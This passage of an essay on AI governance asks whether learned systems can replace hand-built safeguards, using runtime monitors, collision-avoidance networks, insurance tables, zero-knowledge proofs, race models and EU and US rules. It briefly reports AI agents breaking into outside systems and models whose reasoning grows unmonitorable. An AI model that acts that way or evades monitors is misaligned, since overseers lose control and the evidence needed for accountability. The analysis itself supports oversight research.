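### Proposals to protect it by rule

O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines any attempt to hold someone to account for incidents like those in 2026, when agents broke into outside systems. In their view, a developer should not be free to give up scrutiny in exchange for capability, because victims and courts lose the evidence too.

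Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*, podcast host Nathan Labenz proposed a standard under which companies would agree to limit the number of hidden sequential steps a model can take per token. In Geiping's model, a limit of 40 steps would allow nine passes through the repeating block, since 2 + 4 × 9 + 2 = 40. An inspector with access to the model could check compliance without interpreting its reasoning.

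This limit would address architecture but not improvements from lower perplexity, because a better-trained model can do more with the same 40 steps. A minimum monitorability score would cover both causes, but it would rely on measures that OpenAI itself considers imperfect, and it might prevent developers from supervising reasoning in ways that made models safer. Pachocki favours a broader approach, in which widely mandated safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, would determine whether development can continue.

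The closest thing to an existing duty is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the code turns the 2025 paper's request for monitorability reports into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Because the duty is only to report, a company could meet it by accurately describing how much less readable its new model had become.

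## Whether learned systems can meet the same needs

Premise 3 of the argument for keeping a hand-built part is that no learned part meets the need as well. Engineers have found ways to serve the same purpose with a much smaller hand-built part, or with one placed elsewhere. They can put a fixed limit around a learned core, use a learned model to write a rule that people can read, or prove that a secret calculation followed a fixed procedure.

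### A fixed limit around a learned controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, an untrusted high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, runs a machine until the machine gets close to danger. A monitor then switches control to a simple, safe backup controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the idea to engineers who wanted to test new controllers safely on critical systems.

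The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough to prevent an accident. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving vehicles, defines a safe region, the states in which nothing bad has happened, and a smaller recovery region inside it, from which the safe controller can always keep the vehicle safe. Once the vehicle leaves the recovery region, it may be too late to prevent an accident even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

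Suppose a learned controller drives a delivery van, and the safe controller can only brake. The brakes slow the van by at least *b* = 5 m/s². At worst, *t* = 0.5 seconds pass between a check that finds no danger and the moment the brakes take hold, and in that time the learned controller might accelerate by *a* = 3 m/s². To stop before a stationary obstacle, a van moving at speed *v* needs a distance of

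*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b*

The first two terms are the distance the van covers before the brakes take hold, and the last is the braking distance from its new speed. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), *d* is 10.4 + 46.2 = 56.6 metres. The monitor lets the learned controller drive while the nearest obstacle is at least that far away, and otherwise brakes.

| Speed | Distance needed on a good road (*b* = 5) | Distance needed on ice (*b* = 2) |
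|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 18.6 m | 38.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 56.6 m | 125.9 m |
| 30 m/s | 114.6 m | 263.4 m |

A person can check this formula by hand, however large the neural network is. The safe controller also doesn't need to be able to drive. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point and describes the design as separating "capability" from "authority". Claude Code has a similar division, since its deny rules take precedence over the learned classifier.

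The limit reduces performance somewhat. A monitor always set for ice will brake needlessly on dry roads, but setting it for good roads would make it brake too late on ice. With either setting, it may also brake when a skilled driver would have steered around the obstacle.

A more serious problem is that the monitor needs the distance to the obstacle. If a learned vision system supplies that distance, the guarantee is only as reliable as that system, and the formula doesn't help when the system misses a pedestrian. Measuring the distance by radar would avoid this dependence, though radar can fail too.

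Engineers disagree about how much of the arrangement they have to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller performs a single predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards, which is simple enough to study thoroughly.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that even the backup can be a neural network. While the system is running, their software checks each escape plan the backup produces. It stores the plan if it is safe and otherwise uses the last safe one. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

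The check is then the only part that still has to be built by hand. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each use, and someone has to define the danger in terms that software can measure. This is easy for "stop before the obstacle" and very hard for "don't mislead the customer", so fixed limits suit vehicles much better than conversations.

### Compressing the tables of a collision avoidance system

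One well-studied attempt to replace a checkable part with a neural network comes from aircraft collision avoidance. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the planned successor to the system that now warns airline pilots about approaching aircraft. The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can advise a weak or strong turn left or right, or report "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

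Engineers modelled how aircraft move, set penalties for near-collisions and disruptive alerts, and had a computer work out the best advice by optimisation, rather than writing this advice case by case. The result is a table with a score for each of the five advisories in every situation.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table for horizontal turns took up hundreds of gigabytes. A version with 180 times fewer entries still covered 120 million situations and needed over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. They trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, which reduced the storage to about 2.4 megabytes.

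In 10 million simulated encounters, the table led to near-collisions at a rate of 1.472 per 10,000. The first set of 45 small networks did worse, at 1.846. After two improvements to the training, the networks' rate was 1.451, slightly lower than the table's. The difference is about 21 near-collisions in 10 million encounters, which could easily be chance.

Simulations can miss rare failures, so other researchers tried to prove that the networks were safe. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that treats a network as a system of equations and searches for an input that violates a stated property. If no such input exists, the property is proved. One property was that the network always advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But such a proof covers one piece of advice at one moment, so a system can satisfy the property and still steer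 an aircraft into a collision over the next minute.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters by working backwards. They started with every near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They then calculated which situations one second earlier could have led there under the networks' advice, and repeated this until the aircraft were out of the system's range. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight ahead.

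The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. Some of the failures may not be the networks' fault. In one, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get away. Another failure is harder to excuse, because the aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path and the system turned it back in.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a modified system that rounds its inputs, and only under restricted conditions. In one proof, they fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. When they let the intruder fly at any speed in the system's range, they could prove safety only if the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, although the system was meant to work at speeds from 100 upwards. They also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. A batch produced 17 near-collisions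 on average when the aircraft stayed at the same height, but 0.07 when their relative height was changing, so most batches would have missed the second kind of failure.

The networks also performed worse than their good averages suggest when a turn was needed. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks gave the same advice as the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where no turn was needed, but in only 57% to 70% of those that called for one, which are the situations the system exists to handle. Not every disagreement is dangerous, since advising a weak turn instead of a strong one also counts.

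Boniol and colleagues then compressed the tables without learning, using *binary decision diagrams*, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions that merge identical branches. Each 944-megabyte table shrank to less than 3 megabytes and still gave exactly the same advice. The five diagrams together need about 12 megabytes, which is more than the networks need but far less than the 120 that Julian and colleagues considered sufficient. However, the diagrams omit the scores, so they can't yet handle several intruders at once. For a single intruder, premise 1 (that a learned part would do better) seems to be false.

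The study also showed that the checkable version may not be correct. Of ten safety properties that researchers had proposed for the networks, four failed on at least one of the original tables. Engineers could discover this because the diagrams are exact and easy to query, but they still have to decide whether the tables or the properties are wrong.

### A network with a list of its own mistakes

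Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, found a way to keep the network and remove its errors. They ran networks on every situation in a table and stored the right answer wherever a network got it wrong. In use, the software checks these corrections first and runs the network only if there is no correction for the situation. They tested the method on simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems.

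| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Situations the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the 512 megabytes of a current flight management computer. They match the original table in every situation it lists, and the software rounds any real situation to the nearest listed one. A version for the full ACAS X standards would be considerably larger.

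The guarantee comes entirely from the original table, which already contains the required answer for every situation. It doesn't depend on the quality of the network, because a bad network only needs a longer list of corrections. Nobody has such a table for driving through a city or reading a scan, and if they did, a network would be of little use except to save space.

European aviation rules don't require hand-built parts, but the specific rules for machine learning are still proposals. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) listed proposed specifications from 10 November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its technical guidance from 3 June 2026. The agency wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

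The specifications cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. They apply to supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. According to EASA, the June guidance also addresses reinforcement learning and advanced automation that may operate without a person present.

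The agency mainly wants evidence. In its existing guidance, for example, it asks applicants to quantify how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. The usual statistical bounds are too loose for large networks, but Christensen and colleagues can give a figure of zero for every situation in the table. They report that developers have fitted learned systems into conventional certification only up to the middle of the five levels of criticality, for uses such as reading runway signs. Conventional tests are not enough at higher levels.

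### Rating tables that learned models help to write

Most US states require car and home insurers to file their prices with a regulator. Insurers usually base these prices on a *generalised linear model* (GLM), which yields a table of factors to multiply. A 22-year-old with a powerful car might pay $1,260, which is a base price of $600 times 1.5 for age and 1.4 for the car.

A *gradient boosting machine* (GBM) predicts claims by adding up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the others. It can find combinations an actuary has overlooked. Suppose it predicts that young drivers with powerful cars cost 25% more than the table implies. The actuary can add a factor of 1.25 for the combination, raising the price to $1,575, and file the new table without the GBM, so customers can still work out their own price.

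*Introduction to Layered GBM* (McGrath and Milam, 2022), a set of slides from the consultancy WTW, demonstrates the search on a model for deciding which insurance agents' business to review. The model had eight variables, which make 28 possible pairs. The share of customers with convictions had no effect by itself, but its combination with the agent's time in the job was the second most useful item in the model. An actuary who tested variables one at a time would probably have dropped the convictions variable.

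It is hard to say how many insurers do this. In a 2021 WTW survey that McGrath and Milam present, 48% of insurers used GBMs, but only 13% had received approval for one in a price filing, while 86% had received approval for a GLM. None reported a rejection for a GBM, and the other 87% had never sought approval for one. Much of the gap between GBM use and approval presumably comes from insurers who use GBMs to improve simpler models, but some use them for other purposes, such as claims. In a later survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), 54% of 194 home insurers used AI for claims and 35% for setting prices, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC*.

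Regulators sometimes encourage the approach. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Machine learning methods getting approval in P&C rate filings* (2022) reviewed filings from 2019 to 2021 and found that only a few insurers mentioned the machine-learning methods it searched for. All of those insurers' filings were approved. The car insurer GEICO had used a random forest of 800 decision trees, and regulators in Illinois asked whether a GLM could reproduce the forest's predictions so that GEICO would not have to provide all 800 trees. The rules for reviewers also favour GLMs. NAIC's draft manual (2025) had a checklist of required documents only for GLMs, though NAIC planned to add others.

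There is less evidence about the loss of accuracy. Roel Henckaerts, Katrien Antonio and Marie-Pier Côté tested the method on six public insurance claims datasets. They trained a GBM, used it to choose groups and combinations, and fitted a GLM to the result. The GLM closely approximated the GBM, which suggests that the loss is small on ordinary insurance data. This fits Cynthia Rudin's view that readable models often do about as well on structured data. The time actuaries spend may be a bigger drawback. For one set of commercial vehicle ratings, slides from the Insurance Services Office (2019) list six weeks to build a GLM and three days to build boosted trees.

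The filed table fully meets the need for a readable rule, because the table itself is the rule that sets the price. It avoids the problem of a refusal letter that estimates a learned model's reasons. Training produces the proposed contents of the table, while people control its form and approve what goes in it.

However, the table's entries can be less readable than the table itself. S&P Global describes an insurer whose data supplier used a random forest to detect when drivers were handling their phones. A table could have a clear row for phone use and let a customer multiply the factors correctly, but the customer would have no simple way to check whether the random forest had detected phone use correctly. A readable table also doesn't show whether a factor stands in for a characteristic that insurers can't lawfully use, such as race. NAIC's reviewers don't analyse this and leave legal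 compliance to the states.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Some rules would stop working if everyone could read them. If a tax office published its formula for choosing whom to audit, tax cheats could adjust their returns to avoid it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose using cryptography to hold such an office to a fixed procedure without revealing the rule. The procedure might go like this:

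1. Before looking at any returns, the office publishes a *commitment* to its rule. This is a short code, calculated from the rule and a secret random value. Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares a commitment to a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from the code, and the office can't later pretend that it had committed to a different rule.
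2. For each taxpayer, the office publishes a commitment to the data it used and gives that taxpayer the means to open it.
3. With each decision, the office publishes a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives this result.
4. The taxpayer checks the data and runs a public program that checks the proof.
5. If there is a dispute, a court can order the office to reveal the rule and can compare it with the original commitment.

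A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the calculation.

A toy example shows how people can check arithmetic on hidden numbers. Suppose a lender gives an applicant 3 points for payment history and 4 for debt, and wants to prove that the total is 7 without revealing either number. To encode a number *x*, the lender raises 5 to the power of *x*, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. The code for 3 is 10, because 5³ = 125 = 5 × 23 + 10, and the code for 4 is 4. Anyone can multiply the two codes to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. The code for 7 is also 17, so the total is right.

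Anyone could crack these codes by trying every number up to 22. Real systems use enormous numbers, mix in random values, and need more complicated methods to prove multiplications and comparisons. The proofs take a lot of computation because a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a proof system for language models, on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Producing the proof for one run took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) cites 2,646 seconds per token for the same model with a more general system. For a somewhat larger model, it cites an estimate that preparing the commitments for a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days and producing the proof another 18.

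Researchers are making verification faster. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many processors can work at once, and each layer's proof is about 7 kilobytes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster check, which commits to a whole run in under 6 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. This check gives a weaker guarantee than a proof of the whole calculation, and it exposes some of the model's weights.

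Proofs are already practical for smaller models. In 2020 Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues proved the accuracy of a decision tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 cases in 250 seconds, or 0.05 seconds per case. A lender or tax office that uses a model of this size could prove every decision, but this would be impractical for a firm whose agents write millions of tokens a day.

More fundamentally, these proofs show only that the office followed the rule. A lender whose rule is to refuse everyone from one neighbourhood can produce a valid proof for each refusal. A proof also can't correct a mistyped income, although the applicant may notice the mistake when checking their data.

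Houston's teachers could have used such proofs to confirm that the secret software had treated everyone's data the same way. But they would still have had to find errors in the data, and they would have learned nothing about why their scores were low.

Kroll and colleagues argue in the final version of *Accountable algorithms* (2017) that cryptographic tools can help ensure that a system avoids certain kinds of unjust discrimination. For example, a lender might prove that race is not among its system's inputs, or that its approval rates for two groups differ by less than five percentage points. But people have to choose the test, and a lender can satisfy one definition of fairness while violating another.

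### How far the substitutes meet each need

For the four grounds on which a reason can pass the substitution test, the answers differ:

| Ground | Does a learned or cryptographic substitute meet it? | What people still have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Wholly | Agreement on one fixed, public version |
| Evidence | Partly | A record of events outside the calculation |
| Legitimacy | Partly | A rule they are willing to defend |
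| Authority | Not at all | The decision about who may act, and within what limits |

A frozen network can serve as a shared format for coordination, as JPEG AI's trained decoder does, though it is harder to change than a hand-built format.

A zero-knowledge proof is better evidence of what a model calculated than an audit log, because a sound proof, unlike a log, can't misstate the calculation. But it can't show anything beyond the calculation, such as whether an agent also sent an unrecorded email or whether a camera was working. An investigator would still want a log that the agent could not alter.

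Whether a learned system can provide legitimacy depends on the kind of decision. If a short table predicts almost as well as a large model, a learned model can produce the table and people lose very little. For decisions that depend on images or long records, a proof can show that everyone faced the same rule. That is part of legitimate treatment, but a person who was refused still gets no reason for the refusal.

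A learned system can't supply the authority to make decisions, because better predictions and valid proofs don't give it permission to make them. A learned controller can drive a van very well within its limits, but whoever sets those limits must have the right to do so. Only people who think competence alone gives a right to decide would accept a learned substitute for that authority.

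## What competitive pressure does to these reasons

Premise 4 of the argument is that the need for a hand-built part outweighs the lost performance, even when competitors can gain by dropping theirs. The condition for keeping a part took the firm's gain from replacing it as given. A firm with rivals also has to guess what they will do, and may drop a part it would rather keep because it expects them to drop theirs.

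### Two firms and a fine

Two firms sell competing AI agents. Each has a hand-built safeguard that slows its agent down, such as a rule that a person must approve every large payment. If both keep the safeguard, each earns 3. If only one drops it, that firm wins customers from the other and earns 4, while the other earns 1. If both drop it, neither wins customers from the other, accidents drive some buyers away, and each earns 2.

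| Profit of A, profit of B | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Firm A does better by dropping the safeguard whatever B does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if B keeps the safeguard, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops it. B faces the same choice, so both drop it and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

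*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a story with the same order of payoffs. The head of safety at an AI company must choose whether to enforce strict safeguards or quietly loosen them, and a rival faces the same choice. If only the first company is strict, it loses its most lucrative risky customers to the rival, and the world is hardly any safer. If only the first company is lax, it gains the rival's risky customers and still benefits from the rival's safeguards, which keep out many bad actors.

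Now a regulator starts to fine any firm it catches without the safeguard. If the fine is *F* and the chance of getting caught is *p*, dropping the safeguard costs *pF* on average. Dropping it gains a firm exactly 1 in either column of the table, so keeping it becomes the best choice once

*pF* > 1

If the regulator catches a quarter of offenders, the fine must exceed 4, which is more than a firm earns in its best year. If it catches one in twenty, the fine must exceed 20, and a firm might go bankrupt before paying it.

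If the fine is high enough, both firms keep the safeguard, neither pays the fine, and each earns 3, which is more than they would earn without the law. A firm can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while dropping the safeguard.

If the law covers only firm A, perhaps because B operates from another country, A keeps the safeguard to avoid the fine and B drops it. A then earns 1 and B earns 4, whereas A would have earned 2 without any law. This gives A good reason to lobby for repeal or leave the market, and the safeguard protects only the customers who stay with A.

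### Restraint without a fine

The table describes a single choice, but real firms compete for years and can respond to each other. For example, each might keep the safeguard until it notices that the other has dropped it, and then drop its own for good. A firm that breaks ranks earns 4 a round until its rival notices, *k* rounds later, and 2 a round from then on. If firms value each round's profit at a fraction *d* of the round before, keeping the safeguard pays as long as

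3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*^*k*) + 2*d*^*k*, which simplifies to *d*^*k* ≥ ½

With *d* = 0.9, firms can sustain restraint only if they notice a breach within six rounds. With *d* = 0.7, they have to notice it within one. So firms can restrain each other without a law if they notice breaches quickly and are all patient enough. Firms that expect the next two years to decide who wins the market may not be that patient.

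Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied a more detailed version, in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When it is high, only restraint is stable.

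In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down only when racing is very dangerous. Take two evenly matched firms whose profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. By the model's formula, the pair gains from slowing down only if racing carries a disaster risk above about 10% a year. These firms count only their own lost profits, so firms that also cared about harm to others would slow down at a lower risk.

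Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Earlier work suggested that openness could be dangerous too. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also credits them with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives.

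Openness probably has different effects in the two models because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once. A team that learns it is slightly behind is tempted to cut corners, and its rivals can't respond when it does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so openness deters cheating. An inspector who reported whether each firm still had its safeguard, but not how advanced its models were, might deter cheating without tempting firms that are slightly behind to cut corners.

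### Three conditions for survival

A costly hand-built part can survive competition under three conditions:

1. A rule that requires the part binds all serious rivals.
2. Breaches are visible.
3. The part pays its owner.

The last is enough by itself. The others work best together, because a law that covers everyone has no effect if *p* is zero, and visibility without a law works only if rivals are patient.

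A rival is a serious threat if it can take enough business to make compliance not worthwhile. In the table, the rival without a safeguard takes 2 of firm A's 3. A small rival that took only a tenth as much would leave A with 2.8, still more than the 2 it earns when everyone drops the safeguard. A law can therefore exempt small firms without much damage, as long as they stay small.

Some parts' breaches are easier to notice than others. If a firm abandons a shared message format, its partners' software fails at once. If it stops requiring approval for large payments, outsiders may find out only after an accident. A loss of readable reasoning is even harder to notice, because it can happen gradually as a side effect of training, as seems to have been the case with Astra.

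Some parts benefit their owners because partners depend on them, so lock-in protects a shared protocol. Others benefit their owners because the owners bear the harm from their own accidents. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game between two companies in which the unsafe choice advances a company 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earns it more in every round. But each unsafe choice increases the company's own risk of losing everything it has earned, so a company may still do better by playing safe.

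Competition can even increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which several firms build products on one provider's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Accidents add to an agency's costs by damaging its reputation or leading to penalties, so a safer chatbot makes the agency more competitive.

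In an example using Tsoy's formula, two agencies sell similar trips (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical). Each trip costs the agency 0.40, including the cost of accidents, where 1 is the most any customer would pay. If one agency's safety work cuts its cost to 0.30, its profit before paying for that work rises by 63%, and its rival's profit falls by 21%. If both cut their costs to 0.30, each agency's profit rises by only 36%. Part of the gain from being safer is profit the rival loses, so competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

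The result has limits. The provider of the language model may invest too little in safety, because its fees don't capture all the value the agencies get from its safety work. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the agencies pay for their accidents, so the result doesn't cover harm that falls only on other people.

### How far the pressure might go

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that people will not be able to keep AI systems as mere tools, because systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only offer information and leave people to approve and carry out every action. One reason is that a person becomes the slowest step. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast.

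As AI gets faster, human involvement takes up a larger share of the time a task needs. If an agent takes nine minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes one minute to approve it, dropping the approval saves 10% of the time. If the agent becomes ten times faster, dropping it saves 53%.

Gwern's other reason is that acting makes systems more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, or how long to work on a problem, learns more efficiently than one that can't. Gwern also doubts that overseers add much safety in the long run. When people and programs teamed up in chess contests, the people at first improved the programs' play, but the programs later became so good that the people mostly contributed mistakes.

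Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The change to Claude Code's default, which replaced most human approvals with a learned classifier, fits this prediction. But the argument about speed applies mainly to checks done by people. Access lists and logs take almost no time, so they don't become bottlenecks as models get faster.

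*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need disappears. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose to those that hand control to AI systems, and countries face the same pressure from one another.

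Kulveit and colleagues' most serious point for premise 4 is that economic power also shapes the law, as when the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence policy and public attitudes. If so, nobody can treat the fine as fixed. In the two-firm example, a firm earns 4 with an exemption and 3 without one, so it would pay up to 1 a year to keep the exemption. They write that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

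*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios partly for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because a society in serious disorder might not keep building data centres. However, the simpler claim that oversight puts a firm at a disadvantage doesn't depend on that assumption.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI will transform society, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. Regulation, professional norms, inertia and political opposition hold adoption back. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that some fields still used simple statistical models with hand-chosen inputs, and that safety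 was a major reason.

Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would presumably also object to keeping a hand-built part only because it was already there.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. If both firms in the example take ten years to drop their safeguards instead of one, they still end up with 2 each. Slow change alone doesn't preserve a costly part, but it gives a legislature more time to introduce the fine.

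### The European postponement

The AI Act's duties to keep logs, document systems and explain decisions are the clearest test of whether a law can withstand competitive pressure. The Act comes close to binding all serious rivals, because it applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU or whose system's output people use there. A European firm therefore doesn't face unregulated rivals at home, though it may abroad.

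In 2026 the EU postponed the duties before most of them had begun. According to Cooley, companies and member states had complained that the technical standards they needed to show compliance were not ready. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing from August 2026 to December 2027. It moved those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys from August 2027 to August 2028.

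Legislators kept most of the substance of the rules. Providers who decide that their system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, although the European Commission had proposed removing this duty. The legislators also restored a strict test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, and added a ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent.

They softened some other duties. Machinery now falls mainly under its own sector's rules. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to a certain level, and the Commission and member states now support them in this instead. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets can use simpler documentation and have lower caps on penalties.

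The exemption for systems already on the market is a less obvious concession, but it may matter more. A system that reaches the market before December 2027 falls under the high-risk duties only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company can therefore avoid the duties for years by launching early and changing little, which is easier with a fixed scoring model than with an agent that its maker updates every few months.

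The fines may also be too small to deter some companies. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum fine for a large company is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If regulators caught a quarter of offenders each year and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be 0.75% of turnover a year. A company that could gain more than that by ignoring the duties would still have a financial reason to do so, unless the authorities also forced it to withdraw the product.

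The law's main requirements have remained so far, but *pF* is zero for the postponed duties until December 2027. Companies that prepared for the original date paid for compliance early while their rivals waited, and they may be slower to prepare next time. The late standards are a believable reason for one postponement, but a second would suggest that companies can keep putting the duties off.

### American guidance on bank models

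American bank regulators have retreated further. In 2011, after the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks had relied on models that badly underestimated losses, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on how banks should build, test and oversee their models. It called for documentation and for independent reviewers with the authority to challenge a model's developers.

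On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators consider the guidance most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion, and that the new text puts less weight on the independence of reviewers.

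The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* opens by saying that new technology and increased competition have pushed banks towards innovative methods, and that models are essential to keeping banks competitive. Competition may not be why the guidance changed, since banks had also complained that examiners applied the old version too rigidly, especially to small banks.

Supervisors can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. A commentary in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and control AI agents. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office considered the 2011 guidance a rule, whatever its label. But a bank that cuts back on independent review is now less likely to be criticized,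 so *pF* has fallen.

The new definition of a model leaves out fixed rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank may be able to remove simple hand-built rule tables from the list of models it has to manage, which would make them cheaper to keep. The guidance covers an ordinary machine-learning model that replaces such a table, but not an AI agent that does, so this guidance alone would give banks less reason to avoid the agent than the simpler model. The regulators planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, which could lead them to close this gap.

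### A floor under banks' own models

International bank regulation also provides a contrary case, in which regulators put a new hand-built limit on models that banks were already using.

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, to absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital. In 2004 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed to let large banks estimate the risk with their own statistical models instead of a standard table. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money if its model produces a lower risk estimate.

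In 2017 the committee added an *output floor*. Supervisors calculate a bank's required capital from its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Under the floor, this total is

the larger of the models' figure and 72.5% of the standard figure

If the standard formulas give €100 billion and the bank's own models give €85 billion, the bank can use €85 billion. If its models give €60 billion, it has to use €72.5 billion. At a minimum requirement of 8%, it then needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

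Two studies gave good evidence that banks needed such a limit. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks systematically underreported risk when they used their own models, and did so more when they had more to gain. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. Matthew Plosser and João Santos (2018) compared how American banks rated loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan.

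These findings complicate premise 1, that a learned part would score better. A bank's model may well rank borrowers more accurately than a standard table. But the bank builds the model and profits when the model shows less risk, so even a model that would do well in a neutral test can understate the total risk.

The floor works whether or not a supervisor notices that a bank's models are too optimistic, because the bank gains nothing from going below 72.5% of the standard figure. In the two-firm example, this would be like reducing the gain from dropping the safeguard instead of raising the fine. The method suits needs that someone can express as a number. Its drawback is that a bank whose loans are very safe has to hold more capital than they justify, which may encourage it to make riskier ones.

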